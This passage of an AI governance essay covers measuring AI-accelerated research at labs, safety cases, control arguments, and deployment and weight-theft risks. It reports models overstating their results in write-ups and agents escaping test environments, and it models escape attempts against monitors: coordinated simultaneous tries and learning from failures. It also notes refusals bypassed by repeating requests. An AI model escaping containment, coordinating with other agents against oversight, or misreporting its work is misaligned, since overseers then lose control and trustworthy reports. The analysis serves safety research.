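Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, but such reports are weak evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, complained in an earlier post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that the company's staff survey mostly captured "vibes". Counting code is more objective, but coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. With *u* = 2, the formula gives an overall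 speed-up of only 1.2.

### METR's assessment

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) publicly reported that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

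METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

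METR published its review of the August report alongside a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

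METR measured the pace with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

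METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Cotra thinks these findings show that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Read literally, though, the threshold is a little higher than the central estimates. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and its actual pace is only about 1.7 times that. If the pace has tripled, the same calculation gives 2.1, so METR's uncertainty range includes results on both sides of the threshold.

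Outsiders have proposed other explanations for the trend. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time they learned to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited that to AI doing research, since agents were still poor at it. Anthropic's doubling might then come from the same change in training methods, a year later. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay found that METR's published graph is also consistent with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

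The OpenAI precedent shows that a doubled pace can last without much help from AI agents, which is a serious difficulty for anyone relying on the public evidence alone. METR had more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that confidential details could help competitors move faster. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Secrecy will probably remain a problem in measuring a whole laboratory, because the best evidence about how it speeds up its research is also what its competitors would most like to copy.

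### Crossing the line by expectation

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) compares the filing with earlier versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the company had met the threshold without having identified any model that had.

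There is good reason to act on expectations, because a faster trend appears in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously missed a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because it did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

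Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. It is unclear whether that requirement applies when the company has crossed the threshold because of models that do not exist yet. Anthropic's other plans for this stage, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AIs, don't depend on identifying a model.

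Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A pause in releases does not by itself slow research inside the company, where this kind of acceleration takes place.

### Google DeepMind's measurements

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

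The capability index is the better measure because it tracks the result that the threshold is about. The share of code changes that need a human depends partly on company rules. If Google DeepMind let its agents merge minor fixes without asking anyone, the share would fall, but research might be no faster. The 88% figure is also consistent with the eightfold increase in merged code at Anthropic, since a researcher who steers several agents at once can merge much more code while contributing to every change.

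At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors.

Kavukcuoglu's statement does not necessarily contradict the October finding. The pace may have risen in between, as the company released further Gemini 4 models. AI could also be a major factor in progress that stays steady. If new ideas become harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. A threshold that compares today's pace with the past would miss this help. Anthropic's policy partly accounts for it by also considering how fast progress would have been without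 AI, which nobody can observe directly.

### Testing the model instead of the laboratory

The alternative is to test whether models can do the research themselves. METR does this with public models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI set models the particularly demanding task of inventing a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen.

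Both models failed, despite running experiments that cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

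It may seem odd that an Anthropic model scored 2% in the same autumn that METR found Anthropic's progress had doubled. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic's staff also use stronger internal models. But a laboratory can speed up a great deal even if its models never invent a training method. Imagine a researcher who spends 10% of the week thinking of new methods and the other 90% writing code, running experiments and fixing bugs. If AI makes the second part 20 times as fast and does nothing for the first, Amdahl's law gives

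*u* = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/20) ≈ 6.9.

By the earlier formula, this multiplies the laboratory's overall pace by about 1.8, nearly enough to meet Anthropic's threshold. The researcher still comes up with all the ideas, but can try almost seven times as many.

Conversely, a model might invent excellent training methods in Epoch AI's test but make little difference to a laboratory whose staff already have more good ideas than chips to test them on. Security rules can also limit a model's contribution. OpenAI's September pause, for example, stopped agents running on its most capable models from contributing experiments, although the models' weights had not changed.

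Epoch AI's test is therefore better evidence about whether a model could continue research without people, while METR's assessment is better evidence about how soon the next model will arrive. An alignment plan needs both, because a laboratory that looked only at the 2% figure might expect to have far more time than it does.

### The same model at two companies

A model that takes one company past the threshold could leave another well below it. A company with plenty of chips for experiments and researchers used to working with agents would gain much more from the model than one that had just bought access to it.

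The threshold also depends on how fast each laboratory was improving before. Suppose one laboratory used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and now gains 20 with the help of AI, while another used to gain 16 and now gains 24. Only the first has doubled its pace, even though the second is improving faster. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, so the choice of baseline can determine the result.

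A company could cross a threshold based on research pace without training a new model, for instance by letting its agents run experiments overnight instead of waiting for approval. The existing model would be no better at hacking hospitals than before, but the company would build a model that was better at it sooner.

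## Whether safeguards count in judging a system

An AI that could attack a country's hospitals, or double the pace of a laboratory's research, might still be safe to use with enough precautions around it. Whether it counts as dangerous then depends on whether one means the risk before safeguards or the risk that remains with them. Let *r* be the chance that an AI causes a catastrophe in a given period without safeguards, and *f* the share of that chance that the safeguards fail to remove. Then

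remaining risk = *r* × *f*.

Suppose a developer accepts a risk of at most 0.1%. If safeguards don't count, the window for AI-assisted alignment research closes when *r* reaches 0.1%. If they count and remove 95% of the risk, so that *f* is 0.05, the window stays open until *r* reaches 2%. The developer can then work with an AI whose risk without safeguards would be twenty times the limit. Carlsmith's sweet spot ends at the later point, because his definition takes countermeasures into account.

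AI companies also act on the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI released Astra with safeguards after rating it Critical for cyberattacks. Anthropic has released the same model in two versions with different safeguards, which makes it easier to see what the safeguards change.

### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, and Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks were still low. Before allowing widespread use by its own staff, Anthropic also spent 24 hours reviewing the model's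 alignment, which it had not done with any earlier model.

Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two models have the same weights. The difference is that Fable passes requests on certain sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

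Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that in under three months, Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a Mythos-level model to the public. The new model was modestly better at developing cyberattacks than the one Anthropic had held back, so only the new safeguards could justify the change. They greatly reduced scores on tests of cyber abilities. Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8, but Fable 5, the version with the new safeguards, scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

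Anthropic has kept this arrangement since, apart from almost three weeks in June when a US government order forced it to withdraw both versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, released in September, again describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos 5.2.

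The safeguards seem to have little effect on performance outside the restricted fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research by agents. Alignment research may be affected more, because Fable 5 also came with restrictions on work that could speed up frontier AI development, such as building systems for training large models. Anthropic expects these restrictions to leave most AI research unaffected, but some alignment researchers also need to train large models.

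### What each definition concludes

Under a model-level definition, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must get the same verdict because they share a model. Anthropic treats that model as over its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold, but found this much less clear than with earlier models. One reason was an exercise in which teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams that included specialists, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise.

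A system-level definition lets evaluators judge each version separately. Fable 5 has many users, but its safeguards restrict its most dangerous abilities. Mythos 5 makes more of those abilities available to far fewer users, whom Anthropic has vetted. Both deployments could therefore be acceptable, even if offering Mythos 5 to everyone would not be. Anthropic concluded that its protections made the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons low, though not negligible.

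However, the safeguards do not make Fable the safer version in every respect. Its extra filters mainly restrict what users can get from the model, and they do little to stop a misaligned model from causing harm on its own. General release also means that many more organisations use the model. Anthropic therefore had to consider whether a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments, two routes to harm that had not applied to Mythos Preview. It still rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low.

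Anthropic says that when its safeguards keep the risk low, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, since less depends on the answer. This saves effort, but if the safeguards fail or someone steals the weights, the model's risk without safeguards matters again. A developer who has not measured that risk won't know how much depends on the safeguards working.

### Making the case for a whole deployment

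Anthropic's verdicts combine tests of the model with judgements about its safeguards and users. Clymer and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to combine them in 2024, adapting the safety cases that six British industries already used. Their method has six steps. For the hundred research agents in setting (b), which run experiments in a closed cluster, a developer would:

1. Define everything in the deployment and where it will operate. This includes the agents, the models that monitor them, the staff who review alerts and the procedure for stopping a run.
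2. Name the unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders can't steal the weights.
4. Divide the deployment into parts small enough to analyse, such as one agent and its monitor.
5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one by interacting.

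The third step is meant to cover only claims that don't depend on how the AI behaves, but such claims are hard to find when the AI is capable. For example, OpenAI assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet. That seemed to depend only on the network until September's breach showed that it also depended on the model's behavior.

For the fifth step, a developer might combine the risks of the parts as if they were independent, as in the earlier example of a thousand deployments. Clymer and colleagues reject this, partly because it ignores how developers respond to failed attempts. They consider a developer who shuts down every AI after catching the first serious attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and the developer catches it with probability *c*, the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is

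*s* / (*s* + *c*).

With *s* = 2% and *c* = 38%, this is 5%, even if the agents would otherwise keep trying forever. The remaining 60% of attempts fail without anyone noticing. An AI might learn from these failures, so Clymer and colleagues suggest letting it practise before measuring its success rate.

The sixth step matters because the agents might not try one at a time. If all hundred tried at once, the developer would have no chance to respond to the first failure. If each agent has the same 2% chance of success, independent of the others, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. A group of a hundred agents could therefore be very dangerous even if each one looks safe enough alone. Clymer and colleagues also worry that agents could pool their knowledge or threaten to shut down infrastructure that people depend on.

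### Being unable and being prevented

The fifth and sixth steps require reasons to believe that the AIs won't cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues sort these reasons into four kinds, which they illustrate with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the argument depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | What the AI can do in any realistic setting |
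| Control | The robber is in jail | What the AI can do despite the measures around it |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | How the AI behaves when it could do harm |
| Deference | The head of the security firm vouches for it | The judgement and honesty of an AI adviser |

An inability argument is close to a model-level judgement, while a control argument is a system-level one. A control argument can succeed for an AI that would be dangerous without restrictions, but it needs evidence that the restrictions work and that the weights are secure. The case for Fable 5's safety against cyberattacks depends largely on control, since Mythos 5 shows what the same weights can do with fewer restrictions.

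Trustworthiness fits neither definition neatly, because it depends on the model but concerns its behaviour rather than its capabilities. Relying on it would also defeat the purpose of the window, in which developers should not need to trust the AI.

When the window closes depends on whether safeguards count. If they don't, it closes when developers can no longer argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe. If they do, it closes when developers can no longer argue that the measures around the AI would prevent one. A useful window may exist only if safeguards count. Clymer and colleagues expect that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would have some dangerous capabilities, such as surviving and copying itself on the internet at a profit. An AI that could do most alignment research would probably have dangerous capabilities too, so developers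 would have to rely on control to use it.

### Reviews before each change of setting

OpenAI now wants a similar kind of argument to begin during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", thereby admitting that OpenAI's present documents fall short of them.

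OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Staff may give the model internet access it lacked during training, so the argument from the research stage would not justify staff use. After release, OpenAI also has to deal with misuse and with misalignment on a much larger scale.

Once staff use the model, the safety case shifts from what Clymer and colleagues call control towards a mixture of control and trustworthiness. For automated alignment research, the review before staff use may therefore matter more than the review before release.

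A developer that writes and approves its own safety case may overlook the same danger twice. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write an opposing "risk case" so that the decision-maker hears both sides. OpenAI took a step in this direction with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. But an evaluation is less adversarial than a risk case, and it protects people only if the company is prepared to act on bad results.

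### When a better model weakens the case

The main objection to counting safeguards is that their strength depends on the model they restrain. A monitor that catches one model's attempts to escape may miss the next model's. In April, Anthropic warned that without further progress its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic misbehaviour by significantly more advanced systems.

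In the earlier formula, *f* can therefore rise along with *r*. Suppose a new model doubles *r*, the risk without safeguards, from 1% to 2%, and *f*, the share of that risk the safeguards fail to remove, rises from 5% to 20%. The remaining risk goes from 0.05% to 0.4%, eight times as much. A developer who assumed the safeguards would work as well as before would expect 0.1% and conclude that the new model was just within the limit.

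The objection is stronger for takeover than for misuse. Fable's filters have to stop users from misusing it, and those users do not automatically become more skilled when Anthropic improves the model, although other AIs may help them. Anthropic's tests suggested that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. In a takeover attempt, the model itself would look for weaknesses in the safeguards, so any improvement in its hacking or planning could make them less effective.

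Progress can also affect safeguards against misuse. In June, Fable passed sensitive requests to the newest Opus model. By November, the newest was Opus 5.5, but Anthropic normally sent cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, presumably because Opus 5.5 was too capable to serve as a harmless substitute. Without its own safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of cyber abilities, above Mythos 5.1's 61.7%.

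This example also supports the usual reply that a developer can make a new safety case for each model. Anthropic did not have to keep the rule that had worked in June. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and to withdraw approval when it doesn't. The objection therefore rules out permanent approval, but not a system-level definition that ties each approval to a particular model in a particular setting.

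The reply depends on developers having time to make a new case. Anthropic released version 5.1 twelve weeks after version 5, and version 5.2 ten weeks after that. A model can also improve during a training run, before anyone has tested it, so the existing case needs enough margin to cover the improvements that the next stretch of training might produce. OpenAI's proposal to require documentation before a run continues would help only if the documentation covered those possible improvements.

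An attempt to make a new case may also fail. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to argue first from inability, then from control, and then from trustworthiness as AI becomes more powerful. They think convincing arguments for the trustworthiness of advanced AI will probably require fundamental research advances. Alignment research, including any done by AI, would have to produce those advances while control still works.

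## Judging by the intended deployment or the worst plausible one

A safety case for the closed cluster of setting (b) covers only that cluster. If someone copies the weights, or the company later gives its agents internet access, the same model will run in a deployment that nobody has approved. Anyone who judges a model therefore has to choose which deployments to consider, and this choice connects the system-level definition of danger with the model-level one.

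### Three rules

Let *R*(*m*, *d*) be the chance that model *m* causes a catastrophe within a year in deployment *d*, with whatever safeguards *d* includes. A developer could turn this system-level measure into a verdict on the model in three ways:

1. Take the risk in the intended deployment *d*<sub>0</sub>, which is *R*(*m*, *d*<sub>0</sub>).
2. Take the highest risk in any plausible deployment, which is max *R*(*m*, *d*) over every *d* in a set *P*.
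3. Take the average, Σ *p*(*d*) *R*(*m*, *d*), where *p*(*d*) is the probability that the model ends up in *d*.

Under the worst-case rule, once everyone has agreed on *P*, the set of plausible deployments, two developers with the same weights must reach the same verdict, whatever each plans to do with them. The verdict is therefore a property of the model, but it depends heavily on which deployments count as plausible. If *P* contains only the intended deployment, the worst-case rule gives the same answer as the intended-deployment rule. If *P* contains every physically possible deployment, including one where a missile launcher fires when the model prints "yes", almost every model counts as catastrophically dangerous.

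Suppose a developer plans to run the hypothetical model in setting (b), with a hundred agents in a closed cluster. The developer's policy is to go ahead if the risk is below 0.1%, add precautions if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and stop using the model if it is above 1%. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Where the model ends up | Probability | Chance of catastrophe there | Contribution to the average |
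|---|---|---|---|
| Setting (b), as planned | 84% | 0.01% | 0.008% |
| Setting (c), after the company relaxes its limits | 12% | 0.8% | 0.096% |
| With a criminal group that steals the weights | 3% | 2% | 0.060% |
| With everyone, after the weights become public | 1% | 10% | 0.100% |

A developer who judges by the intended deployment finds a risk of 0.01% and goes ahead. A developer who judges by the average risk, which is about 0.26%, adds precautions. A developer who judges by the worst plausible deployment finds a risk of 10% and stops.

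The last verdict assumes that a 1% chance is enough to make a deployment plausible. If the developer ignores anything less likely than 5%, the worst remaining case is setting (c), at 0.8%, and the verdict changes to adding precautions. The developer could even get permission to go ahead by dividing the 12% for setting (c) equally among three slightly different versions, since each would then have a probability of 4% and fall below the cut-off. A usable definition of "plausible" therefore has to specify both a minimum probability and how broadly to describe a deployment.

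The average needs no cut-off for plausibility, and it gives developers credit for better security. Halving the chance that the weights become public would lower it to about 0.21%, while the worst case would stay at 10% unless the halved chance no longer counted as plausible. But somebody has to estimate the probabilities. About 97% of the average in the example comes from deployments the developer never planned, which are the hardest to forecast. If the chance of the weights becoming public were really 10%, the average would be about 1.2% and the developer should stop.

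### How a model gets into a worse deployment

Theft is the most obvious route. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly, protecting model weights would take much more investment than companies seemed likely to make. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that thieves may be able to get weights out of a data centre more easily by compressing them.

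A less complete breach reportedly happened in April 2026, when outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview despite Anthropic's restrictions. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where to find the model from leaked information about the company's past practices. They had kept using it since, though not for cyberattacks. The reports describe access to the model, not possession of its weights, so Anthropic could have cut them off once it found them.

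Some developers publish their weights deliberately. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Hugging Face, where people can download the weights, has since counted about 410,000 downloads in a single month.

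Other people can also train a published model further. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to extra training of the same base model. The score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on real flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and Z.ai says that cyber ability grew faster than it expected. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so a group with similar skill, data and computing power could probably have produced much of this improvement itself, though few groups have all three. Anyone who judged GLM-5.2 by its scores on the day of release would have badly underestimated how capable further training could make it within two months.

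A model can do more with better software and longer runs, without any further training. On another test of attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit. The UK's AI Security Institute thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it did not tune its set-up to each one.

Internal testing can also be a more dangerous deployment than the one a company plans for customers. One of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test had not yet been released (TechCentral.ie, 2026). OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. A judgement based only on the planned product would have assumed guardrails that were missing during the test.

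Companies also have reasons to use their strongest models internally before outsiders can examine them. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A model like that is most valuable to Anthropic in a setting close to (c).

Stix and colleagues also expect growing economic and strategic incentives to use AI in higher-stakes work and to give it broader affordances and permissions. A written policy offers limited protection, because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, and thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

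Finally, a rival may build a model with the same abilities and fewer limits. The first developer's restrictions then do less good, even though its own model still runs in the same places. In April 2026, two companies' models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the AI Security Institute had measured. Rivals may also catch up by stealing ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that stolen techniques could save a competitor years of work. Such techniques are harder to guard than weights because they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The strongest protections would restrict researchers' daily work and might need government help.

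### Why open release is different

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can reverse most of its decisions. It can ban a user, improve a filter or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June under a government order. Nobody could carry out such an order for GLM-5.3, because people around the world already have copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible".

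Publishing the weights in the earlier example would raise the probability in the last row to 100%. The average would become 10%, the same as the worst case, and the intended deployment would include everyone whose computer can run the model. The three rules would then agree, and the developer could no longer improve the verdict by changing its plans. The set of deployments can still grow as people build better software, but it can't shrink. A decision to publish therefore has to remain safe for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

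The safeguards inside a published model offer little protection. People with access to the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI got past the refusals simply by repeating the request a few times.

Irreversibility also preserves the benefits of open models, because users can rely on a model that its developer can't change or withdraw. Some safety research is possible only with the weights. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, for example, practised on small public models. When guardrails on American models stopped Hugging Face from using them to investigate OpenAI's attack, it used GLM-5.2 instead.

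### How long a closed deployment's limits matter

If open models eventually match every closed one, a closed developer's limits only delay unrestricted public access to a given ability. The length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind.

AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind the best closed models on short cyber tasks, and up to seven months behind on long simulated attacks against a network. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the same model's cyber abilities to those of a closed model four months older, and its overall abilities to those of one six months older. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months.

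Epoch AI estimated that open models have lagged by an average of four months in overall ability since January 2026, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate. So it is unclear whether they are catching up in general, even if they have been at hacking. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train their models towards tests they have seen.

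A reasonable estimate is that a closed developer's limits keep a new ability from the public for four to eight months, plus any time before the closed model's release. Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, so Epoch AI's cyber lag would put the end of this period in October or November. The period could easily have lasted longer, because AISI warned that its own estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat April's unusually large jump. In August, GLM-5.3 was still well behind on building attacks, scoring 54.4 on ExploitBench against 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

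A few months can still be valuable. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. If the lag stays constant, defenders get another such period with every new closed model. Z.ai's two weeks of partner access served the same purpose, but many hospitals would struggle to install urgent security updates that quickly.

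The lag between closed and open models is a better guide to the risk of misuse than to the risk of takeover. A criminal may need only one copy of an open model to attack a hospital, so a closed developer's limits are much less useful once such a model is available. A takeover attempt might need 100,000 copies, or access to the code that trains a laboratory's next model, and downloading an open model's weights provides neither. A company's limits on its own agents could therefore matter long after an equally capable open model is released.

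### Foreseeable misuse as a middle standard

Product safety offers a standard between the developer's plan and the worst imaginable case. A manufacturer states a product's intended purpose but must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended uses that are predictable from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a ladder manufacturer should expect someone to stand on the top step despite the warning label, but need not design the ladder to serve as a bridge between two roofs.

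McDermid and colleagues mention a more technical version of an intended purpose, the "operational design domain" of a self-driving car, which specifies conditions such as road layout, speed limits and weather. The maker of a car meant for dry roads should still expect an owner to let it keep driving when snow starts.

For AI, this standard amounts to the worst-case rule with a more definite meaning of "plausible". For the model in setting (b), a developer should expect impatient researchers to start more agents, a manager to approve internet access before a deadline, and users to try to trick the model after release. If the developer publishes the weights, it should also expect people to remove the model's refusals. Past incidents help establish what is foreseeable. After agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, the company could not reasonably call another escape in September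 unforeseeable.

However, "misuse" describes those escapes poorly, because no person misused the model. The standard would have to cover the product's foreseeable behaviour as well as its users'.

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, criticises the whole product-safety approach, arguing that many proposed policies fail to address the realities of creating powerful AI safely. One reason to share this doubt is that product-safety checks usually focus on what reaches the customer. They would miss a model's escape during testing or training unless developers also treated those stages as deployments and began the analysis before the product was finished.

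### Objections to each extreme

Almost any general tool can seem too dangerous when judged by its worst plausible use. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer "that can’t be used for bad things". They recommend judging a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing models and other technology. A chatbot that repeats what is in every library adds little risk, even if its users intend harm.

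One reply is that a threshold for catastrophe is much harder to reach than a threshold for misuse of any kind. A spreadsheet can help the worst possible user commit fraud, but not shut down a country's hospitals. Most general tools would therefore not count as catastrophically dangerous under the worst-case rule, without any comparison being needed.

Marginal risk is still useful for a model that fails, but the baseline must be chosen carefully. Suppose a regulator allows any open release that adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from what is already available. Ten successive models could each pass by adding 0.05 points, and together they would add half a point. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, prevents this. A closed model is also a poor baseline for an equally capable open one, because the closed model's developer can monitor its users. Narayanan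 and Kapoor themselves count that monitoring as a possible advantage of closed models.

Results also go out of date quickly. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. That finding is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, since Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws.

Those discoveries also help defenders, but this benefit is left out under the worst-case rule, which covers only the most harmful deployment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. If he is right, defenders gain more from early access than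 from simultaneous public release, which favours a period of restricted access before any publication.

Judging by the intended deployment has the opposite fault of rewarding optimism. If two companies had identical models, security and commercial pressures, the one that wrote the more modest plan would get the better verdict. A company that honestly predicted its expansion into setting (c) would do worse than one that didn't think about it. End-use controls in export law face a similar difficulty when a buyer's stated purpose turns out to be false.

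The usual reply is to make the plan binding, so that approval lapses if the company adds agents or grants more access. This works well for changes the company chooses. In the invented example, a binding promise to stay out of setting (c) would reduce the average risk from 0.26% to about 0.17%. That is still above the 0.1% at which the developer could go ahead without further precautions, because the promise would not prevent the weights from being stolen or leaked.

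## Lists, purposes and quantities in weapons treaties and export law

Long before anyone had to classify AI models, governments had to decide whether to judge dangerous goods by what they can do or by what their owners plan to do with them. The same solvent can be used to make ballpoint ink or mustard gas, and a rocket that launches satellites can also carry a warhead. Weapons treaties and export laws classify goods by what they are, their intended use and their quantity. Most now combine these tests, largely because weapons programmes evaded governments that relied on only one.

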